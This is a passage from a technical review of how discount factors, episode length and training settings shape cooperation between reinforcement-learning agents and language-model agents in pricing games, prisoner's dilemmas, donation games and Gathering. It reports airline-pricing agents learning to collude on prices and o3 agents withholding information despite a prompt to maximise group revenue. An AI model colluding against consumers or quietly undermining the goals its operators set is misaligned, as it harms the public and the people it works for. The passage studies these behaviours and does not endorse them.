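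The trained DQN agents rebuilt their collusion in every episode. They started with lower prices, raised them step by step, and undercut each other shortly before departure. Students in the four-round games also defected more as the known end approached. PPO agents charged high prices from the first step, which means they had settled on collusion over many episodes of training and did not need to rebuild it. They then undercut each other gradually, but their prices were still collusive at the end. DQN agents without a stock limit also began each episode with high prices.

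To test whether punishment sustained the collusion, Friedrich and colleagues forced one DQN agent to cut its price in step 1 or step 9. The rival responded with only slightly lower prices, and both soon returned to their earlier level. Over the episode, the agent that had cut its price broke even and its rival lost 0.2% of its profit, so the punishment was just strong enough to cancel the gain. PPO agents also punished weakly and tended to reset their prices after a rival's deviation.

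The researchers also mapped how the DQN agents responded to every combination of prices. An agent always lowered its price after a rival's cut, and responded more harshly near the end of an episode. After cutting its own price, an agent returned to its earlier price or a higher one in the middle of an episode, but near the end it cut further, as if expecting a price war. The agents had learned to set prices based on both the rival's last price and the time in the episode, so their high prices were not simply a failure to discover competitive pricing.

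### The effect of episode length

Longer episodes increased collusion for both algorithms. Friedrich and colleagues say this is because agents had more opportunities to punish a price cut. DQN agents also converged less reliably in longer episodes, which they attribute to the larger number of states.

The explanation is plausible, since there is time for a three-step punishment after most steps of a 20-step episode but only after the first two steps of a five-step one. However, the index would rise with episode length even if the agents' behaviour near the end stayed the same. Suppose both airlines earn the monopoly profit until five steps before departure and the competitive profit afterwards. The index is then 0.50 in a 10-step episode and 0.75 in a 20-step one. Comparing prices at the same number of steps before departure would remove this effect.

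Longer episodes also give the agents more experience when the number of training episodes is fixed. Dal Bó designed his fixed-length games to solve this problem by matching their length to the average length of his randomly ending games. The comparison of episode lengths includes no randomly ending games of the same average length, so it shows that longer games with a known end produce more collusion, but not how much more the agents would collude if another step might always follow.

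The study comes closest to removing the known end when it hides the time from the agents. If knowing the departure date had limited collusion, hiding the time should have raised the index, but the index fell slightly for both algorithms. This is weak evidence that knowing the date did not limit collusion, because the agents could still see how many seats were left, and that number falls as departure approaches.

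### How training changed the outcome

PPO agents soon returned to competitive prices and stayed there when the researchers trained them on a very large number of parallel environments. Each update then used many episodes played against the same rival with different random seeds. The market, the payoffs and the episode length were unchanged.

Friedrich and colleagues argue that the variety of episodes makes the learning target noisier, so an agent cannot recognise and adapt to its rival's underlying policy and learns the competitive best response instead. But averaging over more episodes usually makes an update less noisy. Collusion may instead begin when both agents happen to raise their prices in the same few episodes and the next update reinforces this, which becomes less likely when each update averages over many episodes. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.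 Either way, the result matters to practitioners, who often add parallel environments just to train faster and might not expect this to change whether agents cooperate.

Other settings also affected how much the agents colluded. Agents competed more at low learning rates. PPO agents colluded more when they trained for more passes over each batch of data, and DQN agents colluded more when they stored more past experience. The researchers suggest that a large store helps collusion because any single price cut by the rival is less likely to appear in the next update.

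### Does imperfect learning explain the collusion?

Friedrich and colleagues attribute the collusion to imperfect learning. Agents can discover by trial and error that a late price cut goes unpunished, but they are unlikely to find every further step of backward induction by exploring at random.

The size of the incentives supports this, because each step of unravelling gains an agent little, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Undercutting a rival only in the last step adds about 72 to a total profit of about 6,750, or 1%. The DQN agents behave as one would expect if unravelling had begun and then stalled.

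The explanation fits the PPO agents less well. They were still charging collusive prices at departure, when undercutting raises profit whatever the rival does next. An agent can learn this by comparing immediate profits in a single step, without any chain of reasoning, so these agents had missed even the easiest part of the argument.

More training did not reduce collusion either. With limited stock, the collusion index levelled off and stayed level when the researchers extended training. Without a stock limit, it kept rising throughout the run. Learning seems to have settled at a point that is not an equilibrium of the finite game, at least for as long as the researchers trained the agents. If the agents had merely been slow to find the equilibrium, collusion should eventually have declined.

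Backward induction therefore poorly predicts what independent deep learners will do, even when the horizon is short and the agents can observe the time. The finding also makes cooperation harder to interpret. Agents that cooperate in a fixed-length game may be responding to the threat of punishment in the remaining steps, or they may have failed to find a profitable deviation, and the collusion index alone does not distinguish between these explanations.

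### Telling language models how long the game lasts

With language models, an experimenter can state the horizon in the prompt, along with the rules and payoffs, and the model replies with its move. Its weights do not change during the game, so a discount factor in the prompt is a fact about the game that the model can use or ignore, rather than the γ of a training objective.

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to such information in a donation game. Only one agent in each pair, the donor, makes a choice, which is whether to give up c so that the other agent, the recipient, gains b. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can't reward or punish the donor directly. In one version, however, the recipient publishes a message about the donor that all agents can read. The researchers call these messages gossip, and the recipient gives each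 one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

With gossip, self-interested agents can sustain cooperation in an endless game if the discount factor γ is at least c/b, the grim-trigger threshold. Defection is the only subgame perfect equilibrium if the game has a known length or there is no gossip.

The researchers tested eight models, which they classed as chat or reasoning models, with five runs in each condition. The table gives the share of donors that cooperated when the prompt described an endless game with γ = 0.99.

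| Model | Type | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | Chat | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Chat | 0.36 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Chat | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | Chat | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | Reasoning | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | Reasoning | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | Reasoning | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| o4-mini | Reasoning | 0.00 | 0.98 |

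When the prompt gave the game a fixed length, the reasoning models mostly defected even with gossip, while some chat models still cooperated at high rates. Cooperation generally increased with the discount factor given in the prompt, especially among the reasoning models, and collapsed when future rewards were heavily discounted. In their written reflections, reasoning models used the discount factor to weigh what they would give up by donating against later benefits.

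The prompt described an endless game, but each agent played only about eight rounds, so the models responded to the length they read about rather than one they had experienced. The number of rounds can be worked out from the image score that Zhu and colleagues report, which is the number of times an agent donated minus the number of times it refused. Groups that always cooperated scored exactly 4, so each agent made four decisions as a donor and, because agents alternated between roles, received about as many times.

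These results are almost the reverse of those in the pricing experiment. The reasoning models mostly defected in games with a known end without any training on the game, whereas the airline agents did not reach that equilibrium in up to 50,000 episodes. A language model may have been trained on text about backward induction and can apply it as soon as the prompt mentions a last round. The airline agents, which used PPO and DQN, could learn that a deviation raises profit only by trying it and observing the result.

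The prompts may also have encouraged such reasoning. The prompt for a related investment game describes the model as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and some versions also explain how to look for equilibria in finite and endless games. Zhu and colleagues found that this explanation helped some weaker models but was not the main reason for cooperation. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the contrast between chat and reasoning models may not hold for newer ones.

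These results show that a model can recognise when a long horizon makes cooperation worthwhile. They cannot show whether raising γ in training would make a reinforcement learner cooperate, because the learner is not given its discount factor as an input and has to estimate from play how much it loses to retaliation. A language model trained on the game by reinforcement learning would have a stated horizon, an actual episode length and a training discount factor, and an experimenter would need to vary each separately.

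### When the horizon is not the cause

The instructions in a prompt can change cooperation a great deal even when the horizon stays the same. In one game in *Theory of Scene*, five agents draw on a shared resource that regrows, for up to 12 rounds, and the resource collapses if it falls below 5 units. All agents ran on the same language model, and the researchers changed only the reasoning steps that the prompt asked for. Averaged over three scenarios, the resource survived for 16% to 85% of the 12 rounds, depending on the prompt.

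Telling agents to predict what the others would do was one cause of early collapse, because an agent that expected the others to harvest heavily had a reason to do so first. The most successful prompt asked each agent to work out from the shared situation how the group should divide the resource. Experiments that vary the stated horizon should therefore keep the reasoning instructions identical, since changing them can matter more than changing the horizon.

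Language models may also fail to cooperate when there is no temptation to defect. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, placed ten agents in a 20-round task in which each needed information that others held. Sending information did not reduce the sender's payoff, and the prompt told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a perfectly cooperative program, o3-mini 50% and o3 17%.

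The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to test whether the agents were unwilling or unable to cooperate. When a program answered every request for information, o3 reached 95% of the program's performance, so it could do the rest of the task well. When the program made all the requests and o3 only had to answer them, its performance fell to 15%. The agents were withholding information that they could have sent without penalty.

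Agents gain nothing by defecting in this task, so future rewards have no temptation to outweigh and the critical discount factor is 0. A short horizon therefore cannot explain the failure to cooperate, and Yadav and colleagues report that their results held in longer runs. But a small payment for sharing increased cooperation in the models that had withheld information. When language-model agents defect in a social dilemma, it is therefore worth testing them in a version where defecting gains them nothing before attributing the defection to a short horizon.

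## What raising the discount factor does to pairs of learners

Economists have trained pairs of learning algorithms while varying only the discount factor γ and the payoffs. Cooperation mostly rises with γ, but it often becomes common only when γ is far above the critical discount factor. In some settings, raising γ further reduces cooperation or prevents the learners from settling at all.

### Twelve games for algorithms and people

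*Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared Q-learning algorithms with human players in the same twelve prisoner's dilemmas. In every game, the payoffs were T = 50 for defecting against a cooperator, P = 25 for mutual defection and S = 12 for cooperating with a defector. The games combined a mutual cooperation payoff R of 32, 40 or 48 with a discount factor γ of 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 0.95.

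Each algorithm was an independent tabular Q-learner that remembered one round. It chose actions at random very often at first and less often as training went on. Training was one continuing game with no episode endings, so only γ limited the horizon. Training usually stopped once neither algorithm had changed its policy for 100 million rounds. The researchers then froze the policies and measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. They trained 1,000 pairs for each game.

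For the human players, γ was the probability that the game continued after each round. Kasberger and colleagues took the human results for eight of the games from earlier laboratory studies and ran the other four themselves, with 240 participants. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, first for the algorithms and then for people.

| | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical γ for grim trigger | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
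| γ = 0.5 | 0 / 8 | 0 / 21 | 3 / 45 |
| γ = 0.75 | 0 / 19 | 0.35 / 60 | 31 / 68 |
| γ = 0.9 | 9 / 36 | 39 / 80 | 66 / 89 |
| γ = 0.95 | 38 / 52 | 55 / 83 | 60 / 88 |

People cooperated more in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Among the algorithms, cooperation never fell as γ rose, except in the last step at R = 48. Across all the learning rates and exploration schedules tested with these one-round memories, a 0.1 increase in γ was associated with about nine percentage points more cooperation.

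The averages don't show how much pairs differed. At R = 40 and γ = 0.9, the mean cooperation rate was 39% and the standard deviation across runs was 45 percentage points, close to the largest possible for that mean. Most pairs must therefore have cooperated nearly always or nearly never.

### Defection well above the threshold

The result for the game with R = 40 and γ = 0.75 is the hardest to explain. The critical discount factor is 0.40 for grim trigger and tit-for-tat and 0.67 for win-stay lose-shift, both below γ, so steady cooperation is the best reply to a partner using any of the three. People cooperated about 60% of the time in this game, while the algorithms cooperated 0.35% of the time and about 99% of them learned to always defect.

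Other settings did not change this result. Cooperation stayed at 0.5% or below with five other sets of starting estimates. It was 2% with a memory of two rounds, 0.5% with a memory of three rounds, and zero with fifty times as much exploration.

Dal Bó's students also often defected in games where mutual cooperation was an equilibrium outcome. Economists commonly attribute this to the risk of cooperating with a partner whose strategy is unknown, and measure that risk with the basin of attraction of always defecting. Suppose a player must choose between grim trigger and permanent defection, and thinks the partner is choosing between the same two strategies. The discounted returns at R = 40 and γ = 0.75 are as follows.

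| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays grim trigger | 160 | 87 |
| Player always defects | 125 | 100 |

A grim trigger player earns 40 in every round against another grim trigger player, for a discounted total of 40/0.25 = 160. Against a permanent defector, it earns 12 in the first round and 25 in every later round, for a total of 12 + 75 = 87. A permanent defector earns 50 + 75 = 125 against grim trigger and 25/0.25 = 100 against another permanent defector.

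Grim trigger therefore does better by 35 if the partner plays it too, and worse by 13 if the partner always defects. If p is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger, choosing it is worthwhile when

35p ≥ 13(1−p), or p ≥ 13/48

which is about 0.27. The basin of attraction of always defecting is the range of beliefs below this value. For general payoffs its size is

(P−S) / [(P−S) − (T−R) + γ(R−P)/(1−γ)]

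as long as γ is above the critical value for grim trigger. A higher γ shrinks the basin, because it increases what two cooperators gain later and leaves the loss from one exploited round unchanged.

A player who thinks cooperation and defection are equally likely should cooperate whenever the basin is smaller than 1/2. Economists call grim trigger risk-dominant in this case, and people in laboratory experiments cooperate more when it is risk-dominant. The basin in this game is 0.27, well below 1/2, so the measure predicts cooperation, but the algorithms failed to cooperate.

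| Game | Size of the basin | Algorithms cooperate (%) | People cooperate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R = 40, γ = 0.5 | 0.72 | 0 | 21 |
| R = 48, γ = 0.5 | 0.38 | 2.75 | 45 |
| R = 40, γ = 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 60 |
| R = 32, γ = 0.9 | 0.22 | 9 | 36 |
| R = 48, γ = 0.75 | 0.16 | 31 | 68 |
| R = 40, γ = 0.9 | 0.09 | 39 | 80 |

The basin matches the broad pattern, since the algorithms cooperated noticeably only where it was below about a quarter. But they cooperated more with a basin of 0.38 than with one of 0.27, and its definition doesn't imply a cutoff at a quarter. The measure also assumes a choice between two complete strategies, one of which these algorithms almost never learned.

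Even a large incentive to keep cooperating does not help learners that never start, so a thin margin is not a better explanation for the lack of cooperation. The algorithms that sustained full cooperation in other games often used win-stay lose-shift. At R = 40 and γ = 0.75, cheating a partner that uses this strategy gains 10 now and loses 0.75 × 15 = 11.25 in the next round. Cooperating is therefore better by only 1.25 in a total of 160, a difference of less than 1% that a learner could easily miss. But at R = 48 and γ = 0.5, the margin is 9.5 in a total of 96, and the algorithms still cooperated less than 3% of the time.

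### A frontier fitted to simulations

Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, looked for a formula that separates games in which Q-learners cooperate from those in which they defect. His learners also remembered one round, but they explored at a constant rate ε. Both ε and the learning rate α were between 0.01 and 0.1.

Schaefer borrowed the formula from evolutionary game theory. In the model, some players in a large population use grim trigger, the rest always defect, and the strategy that earns more spreads. The share of grim-trigger players grows toward 1 if it is above the edge of the basin and shrinks toward 0 if it is below. The population behaves like a ball on a hill that peaks at the edge of the basin. He compared the energy the ball would gain by rolling down to full cooperation with what it would gain by rolling down to full defection.

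With his definitions and a basin of size q, the ratio of the two energies works out as

(1−q)³(1+q) / [q³(2−q)]

Cooperative strategies began to appear in his simulations when this ratio approached a critical value of

[γ/(1−γ)] × K(α) × ε

where K(α) is a correction that he estimated from the simulations. Schaefer argues that the energy ratio contains more information than the size of the basin. But the first formula depends on the payoffs and γ only through q, so it ranks games exactly as the basin does. What the frontier adds is a critical value that changes with γ, the learning rate and exploration. The table shows both sides for R = 40, with K(α)ε set to 1.

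| γ | Basin q | Energy ratio | γ/(1−γ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.722 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.271 | 14 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.094 | 510 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 5,061 | 19 |

Raising γ increases both the ratio and the value the ratio has to reach. The ratio grows much faster, so raising γ favours cooperation on balance.

Schaefer sets K(α)ε to 1 when he applies the frontier to people. This puts the game with R = 40 and γ = 0.75 on the cooperative side, since its ratio is 14 and the critical value is 3. That result matches the behavior of the human players but not that of the algorithms. To match the algorithms, K(α)ε would have to be nearly 5 or more. The formula does not strictly apply to Kasberger and colleagues' learners, because their exploration died out during training.

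Schaefer reports correlations above 0.8 between the cooperation rates of people and of Q-learners in similar games, so the two groups respond to much the same features of a game, even where they cooperate at very different rates. He describes the approach as exploratory and does not derive the frontier from the learning rule. His definition of cooperation is also loose. It requires only that a pair resumes cooperation after mutual defection and that neither agent repeatedly exploits the other, so a pair that cooperates every other round can meet it.

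### A route from defection to cooperation

Both measures compare finished strategies, but a learner has to reach a strategy by changing one estimate at a time. Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Q-learning can get from permanent defection to win-stay lose-shift, and worked out which starting estimates allow it.

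Their agents play against copies of themselves that use the same table of estimates, so both always have the same policy. In the main example, T = 3.8, R = 3.6, P = 2, S = 1.8 and γ = 0.6. These payoffs are unusually favourable to cooperation, since win-stay lose-shift needs a γ of only 0.125.

Suppose there is no exploration, the agents defect in every state and both have just defected. Learning then goes through three stages.

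1. Both agents keep defecting. Their estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls toward P/(1−γ) = 5, the value of defecting forever. If their estimate for cooperating in that state started above 5, it eventually becomes the higher of the two, and both agents switch to cooperation in the same round.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation now falls toward 6.5, the value of this alternation. If the estimate for cooperating in that state started above 6.5, both agents switch again.
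3. They now cooperate after mutual cooperation and after mutual defection, which is win-stay lose-shift. The estimate for continued cooperation rises toward R/(1−γ) = 9, so nothing prompts another switch.

The theorem also requires the first of these starting estimates to be below 6.5 and the second below 9. Agents that start with lower estimates can stay in permanent defection or in the alternating stage, even though γ is almost five times the critical value.

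Bertrand and colleagues proved a weaker result for agents that explore. If the learning rate and exploration rate are small enough, the agents reach either win-stay lose-shift or the alternating strategy with high probability. Alternating agents cooperate only half the time, so this theorem does not guarantee full cooperation. In simulations with 100 runs per combination of settings, an exploration rate of 0.2 produced no cooperation.

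Under these conditions, raising γ also raises the level that the first estimate must exceed. That level is P/(1−γ), which is 5 at γ = 0.6, 20 at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99. A starting estimate of 6 is therefore optimistic at γ = 0.6 but very pessimistic at the two higher values. An experimenter who raises γ without changing the starting estimates makes them less optimistic, which can work against cooperation. Dividing each starting estimate by 1−γ keeps it equally optimistic at every γ.

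The proof depends on the shared table. Two separate learners may reach the first switch at different times, and the one that cooperates first receives S, which lowers its estimate for cooperating. This could partly explain why Kasberger and colleagues' algorithms failed at R = 40 and γ = 0.75, since each had its own table and lost 13 points on a failed attempt. Neither study tests this explanation. Bertrand and colleagues note that, in earlier simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn, separate learners kept changing strategies but played win-stay lose-shift most of the time.

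### Pairs that stop halfway

Kasberger and colleagues also found the alternating strategy, which they call win-shift lose-shift. An agent with this strategy cooperates only after both agents have defected. The table gives the percentage of algorithms that learned each strategy in the four games with the highest γ and R.

| Strategy | R = 40, γ = 0.9 | R = 40, γ = 0.95 | R = 48, γ = 0.9 | R = 48, γ = 0.95 |
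|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 43.1 | 23.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Win-shift lose-shift | 7.2 | 8.9 | 56.2 | 64.2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 18.4 | 18.4 | 15.3 | 9.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 6.8 | 18.5 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| Always cooperate | 6.1 | 13.3 | 10.6 | 7.1 |
| Other | 18.4 | 17.5 | 6.5 | 9.7 |

People hardly used win-shift lose-shift or win-stay lose-shift in these games. Between 83% and 95% of people played grim trigger, tit-for-tat or a variant of one of these. The algorithms almost never learned grim trigger.

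No discount factor makes win-shift lose-shift a best response to itself. At R = 48, each agent in a pair that uses it alternates between 48 and 25 points. An agent that also defects when its partner cooperates alternates between 50 and 25, and its partner's behaviour stays the same. Always defecting is therefore the best reply at every γ, although it earns only 2 more points every other round.

The algorithms miss this gain because they rely on an outdated value estimate. Once they have settled into alternating, they rarely visit the state in which one agent has just defected against a cooperating partner, so their estimate for that state may date from earlier in training, when both agents always defected. At γ = 0.95, the correct value of defecting there is 724, but an estimate from that earlier period is 500. The table shows how this affects the choice after mutual defection.

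| Choice after mutual defection | Return with correct values | Return with the outdated estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 48 + 0.95 × 724 = 736 | 736 |
| Defect | 50 + 0.95 × 724 = 738 | 50 + 0.95 × 500 = 525 |

The true advantage of defecting is 2 points at any γ, but the error in the outdated estimate grows with γ, from 39 points at 0.75 to 109 at 0.9 and 224 at 0.95. A more patient learner can therefore be further from detecting that its strategy is exploitable.

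### Why cooperation fell between 0.9 and 0.95

At R = 48, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 lowered the algorithms' cooperation from 66% to 60%. Kasberger and colleagues attribute the fall to win-shift lose-shift, whose share rose by eight percentage points. If the additional algorithms playing it would otherwise have cooperated all the time, this rise would account for about four of the six points. Cooperation fell more with a memory of two rounds, from 59% to 49%, and again by about six points with three rounds, from 52% to 46%. Cooperation among people also fell, but only by one point, well within the variation between groups.

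The starting estimates seem to partly cause the fall in cooperation. They were about 6/(1−γ) in the main runs, less than an agent would earn even if its partner exploited it in every round. Kasberger and colleagues also tried five sets of higher estimates, and the fall disappeared with four of them. At γ = 0.95, cooperation ranged from 60% with the lowest starting estimates to 75% with the highest. At γ = 0.9, it was between 66% and 68% whatever the starting estimates.

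Training at γ = 0.95 may have been too short to correct the starting estimates, which would explain this result. When an action leads back to the same state, each update removes a fraction α(1−γ) of the error. With the learning rate α = 0.15 used here, halving the error takes 46 updates at γ = 0.9 and 92 at γ = 0.95. Random exploration visited each table entry only about 20 times. Entries that the learner's policy also visited received more updates, but many entries probably still reflected their starting values when exploration ended.

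More exploration also removed the fall. The table compares the main runs with runs that had fifty times as many exploratory visits and with runs in which the exploration rate never dropped below 5%. The settings listed for the last set also include a slower decline in exploration than in the main runs, so the 5% minimum may not be the only difference.

| Game | Main runs (%) | Fifty times more exploration (%) | At least 5% exploration (%) |
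|---|---|---|---|
| R = 40, γ = 0.75 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| R = 40, γ = 0.9 | 39 | 20 | 3 |
| R = 40, γ = 0.95 | 55 | 85 | 74 |
| R = 48, γ = 0.75 | 31 | 27 | 16 |
| R = 48, γ = 0.9 | 66 | 81 | 84 |
| R = 48, γ = 0.95 | 60 | 91 | 92 |

With more exploration, the effect of γ is much more abrupt. At R = 40, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95 adds 16 percentage points in the main runs, 65 with fifty times more exploration and 71 with the 5% minimum. An experimenter who tried only one exploration schedule could conclude either that γ matters a little or that it decides the outcome, depending on the schedule. In the more cooperative games, more exploration also made win-stay lose-shift more common than win-shift lose-shift, which fits the explanation based on outdated estimates.

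At lower values of γ and R, exploration reduced cooperation instead. This is consistent with Geng and colleagues' formulas for the donation game, in which exploration raises the γ required for win-stay lose-shift. With R = 32, γ = 0.95 and fifty times more exploration, 92% of the algorithms always defected. Win-stay lose-shift cannot be an equilibrium in this game, because T + P = 75 is more than 2R = 64, although Kasberger and colleagues describe it as one. Grim trigger would still have sustained cooperation.

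Changing partners had a larger effect than raising γ from 0.9 to 0.95. In the main runs, each algorithm kept the same partner throughout training. The researchers also trained groups of ten, in which agents played games of random length and then switched partners, as people do in laboratory experiments. Cooperation stayed below 10% except at γ = 0.95 with R = 40 or 48. Win-shift lose-shift disappeared, and most of the remaining cooperation came from grim trigger and similar strategies. Training in groups also took longer, and Kasberger and colleagues do not settle how much of the change this explains. When they kept the same pairs but divided play into games of random length, the results resembled the main runs, including the fall at R = 48.

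### Patience that keeps learners from settling

In all these runs, researchers measured cooperation only after the policies had stopped changing or exploration had become rare. Learners that keep exploring and updating may never reach that point. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, found that raising γ can itself prevent convergence.

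In one study, two Q-learners played the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agents had no memory of past rounds, so no discount factor γ could make cooperation the better action. Each agent estimated the value of cooperating and the value of defecting, then used Boltzmann exploration to choose an action, with probabilities that depended smoothly on the difference between the two estimates. The temperature, which determines how random the choices are, was constant.

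Goll and colleagues' model shows that, under some conditions, the agents' cooperation was temporary but lasted long enough to look stable. Learning had slowed in a region that it would eventually leave, and until then the cooperating agents were open to exploitation. A long cooperative phase is therefore weak evidence that an equilibrium supports the cooperation.

At lower values of γ in the model, the agents' probabilities of cooperating settle at a single point. When Goll and colleagues increased γ past a certain value, this point became unstable and the probabilities circled around it indefinitely, a change called a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation. A cooperation rate measured at the end of training would then depend on when training stopped.

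γ cannot affect which action is better in this game, so its effect must come from how the agents learn. Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action the agent has just taken. Earlier mathematical models assumed that both estimates changed in every round, and γ dropped out of their equations. Goll and colleagues' model accounts for how often each action occurs, and it produces the oscillations.

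Raising γ seems to matter because it makes the value estimates change more when a partner changes its behavior. If a partner switches from always cooperating to always defecting, the value of the game to an agent that cooperates and defects in step with it falls from 3/(1−γ) to 1/(1−γ), a drop of 20 points at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99. The agent's estimate for the action it is using often adjusts fairly quickly, while its estimate for the other action lags. The true values of the two actions differ by only 1 or 2 points, so the lag can easily reverse their estimated order. Each reversal changes what the partner experiences, which can trigger another reversal.

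The older models describe learners that play many rounds with fixed policies and then update all their estimates from the averages. Learners that use batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 rounds match these models well. In this game, batches of that size should therefore remove most of the influence of γ, along with the oscillations it causes.

Another result sometimes read as evidence against patience comes from a pricing game. Kasberger and colleagues report that *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that collusion between Q-learners did not always increase with the discount factor, though it did when the discount factor was already fairly high. The exception must therefore lie at lower values, unlike the fall between 0.9 and 0.95 at R = 48. In both cases the relationship can change direction, but the results do not point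 to a common discount factor above which more patience stops helping.

### Evidence from neural networks

The learners so far in this section all used small tables. Bertrand and colleagues also trained a deep Q-network, with one hidden layer of 32 units, on their version of the game. They first trained it against a partner that acted randomly, to produce the starting estimates that their theory requires. Against such a partner at γ = 0.6, cooperating is worth about 7, which is slightly above the theorem's limit for the first estimate but high enough for both switches. The network then played against itself while its exploration rate fell from 0.5 to 0.01.

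The deep network went from always defecting to win-stay lose-shift after about 6,000 of 10,000 training iterations. The result comes from five runs in one game with favourable payoffs. The description of the experiments gives γ as 0.6 throughout, while the list of settings for the deep network gives 0.8. Both values are far above the 0.125 that win-stay lose-shift needs, so the discrepancy does not affect the main finding that a neural network can follow roughly the route in the proof.

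Bertrand and colleagues did not compare different values of γ, so we cannot tell from their run what raising it does. Kasberger and colleagues, Schaefer, and Goll and colleagues did study γ, but they did not train neural networks in those studies. Kasberger and colleagues cite work by Hettich in which learners with neural networks produced results similar to those of Calvano and colleagues' tabular learners, but in a pricing game. In an earlier version of their paper, Kasberger and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, whose cooperation did not respond to the discount factor or to R. The newer language models in Zhu and colleagues' donation game did respond, but the discount factor was not a training setting in either study.

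Learners that use networks may behave differently from those that use tables. In a table, an outdated estimate stays the same until the learner visits that entry again, which is how win-shift lose-shift persists. In a network, updates from other states can also change the estimate, which might correct it or introduce a new error.

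## Checking whether cooperation or defection pays late

In the prisoner's dilemmas discussed so far, defecting brings an immediate gain and retaliation comes later, so a higher γ strengthens the incentive to cooperate. But in a game played over many steps, an agent may have to give something up now to gain from defecting later. In that case, a higher γ makes defection more attractive.

### More defection at higher γ

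Leibo and colleagues appear to have reported the first deep learning result on this point. They trained pairs of independent deep Q-networks on Gathering and a second game, Wolfpack, in 1,000-step episodes with a default γ of 0.99.

In Gathering, agents collect apples and can tag a rival with a beam to remove it for a while. The researchers measured defection by how often an agent fired the beam while both agents were in play. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are close enough. Defecting means hunting alone, which the researchers measured by the average number of wolves present at a capture.

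Agents with a higher γ defected more in both games, though Leibo and colleagues do not give the size of the effect. For Gathering, they suggest that the cause is the delay between tagging a rival and benefiting from it. Consistent with this explanation, even agents with a high γ did not learn to defect when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them, because removing the rival gained them nothing.

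### A worked example of tagging

Suppose that tagging a rival costs the learner one apple, which it could have collected in the time it spends aiming. The learner then collects an extra 0.1 apples per step from step 5 to step 29, while the rival is away. The discounted gain is

0.1 (γ⁵ + γ⁶ + … + γ²⁹) = 0.1 (γ⁵ − γ³⁰) / (1−γ)

The gain from tagging is worth 2.11 apples at γ = 0.99, which makes tagging worthwhile, but only 0.55 apples at γ = 0.9, which does not. Tagging and not tagging are equally good at a γ of about 0.943. Peaceful behaviour therefore requires a γ below this threshold, unlike cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, which requires a γ above some threshold.

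Retaliation complicates this. Suppose the rival returns and tags the learner at step 60, so the learner misses 0.1 apples per step for 25 steps. All amounts in the table are in apples.

| γ | Gain while the rival is away | Loss from retaliation | Net result without retaliation | Net result with retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 0.95 | 1.12 | 0.07 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
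| 0.97 | 1.53 | 0.29 | +0.53 | +0.24 |
| 0.99 | 2.11 | 1.22 | +1.11 | −0.10 |
| 0.999 | 2.46 | 2.33 | +1.46 | −0.87 |

With retaliation, tagging is worthwhile only when γ is between about 0.946 and 0.988. An experimenter would therefore conclude that patience makes agents more aggressive when comparing 0.9 with 0.97, but less aggressive when comparing 0.97 with 0.99.

Retaliation probably did little to deter Leibo and colleagues' agents. Their networks chose each action from the current observation and had no memory, so a returning agent could not make its behaviour depend on whether its rival had tagged it. If the rival fires whenever it can, the learner cannot avoid later attacks by holding its own fire, so the loss from those attacks does not affect which choice earns more. Leibo and colleagues report that two aggressive agents typically took turns removing each other, which gave each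 some time alone with the apples.

The discount factor can determine whether a game is a social dilemma. Leibo and colleagues define T, R, P and S for a sequential game as the discounted returns of whole policies. In the example without retaliation, exploiting a peaceful rival returns more than leaving it alone when γ = 0.99, so T is greater than R. When γ = 0.9, T is less than R and the temptation to exploit disappears, although the rules are the same.

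### Why patience might produce lone wolves

Leibo and colleagues do not explain the result in Wolfpack, and the timing of rewards alone suggests the opposite. Suppose a wolf beside the prey can capture it now for a reward of r, or wait 10 steps for its partner and receive a larger reward R′. If each new hunt takes 20 steps, always capturing alone is worth r/(1−γ²⁰) and always waiting is worth γ¹⁰R′/(1−γ³⁰). Waiting is better if R′ is at least 3.1 times r at γ = 0.9, but only 1.6 times r at γ = 0.99. The required ratio falls as γ rises for any waiting time and any length of hunt, so a wolf with a higher γ has more reason to wait.

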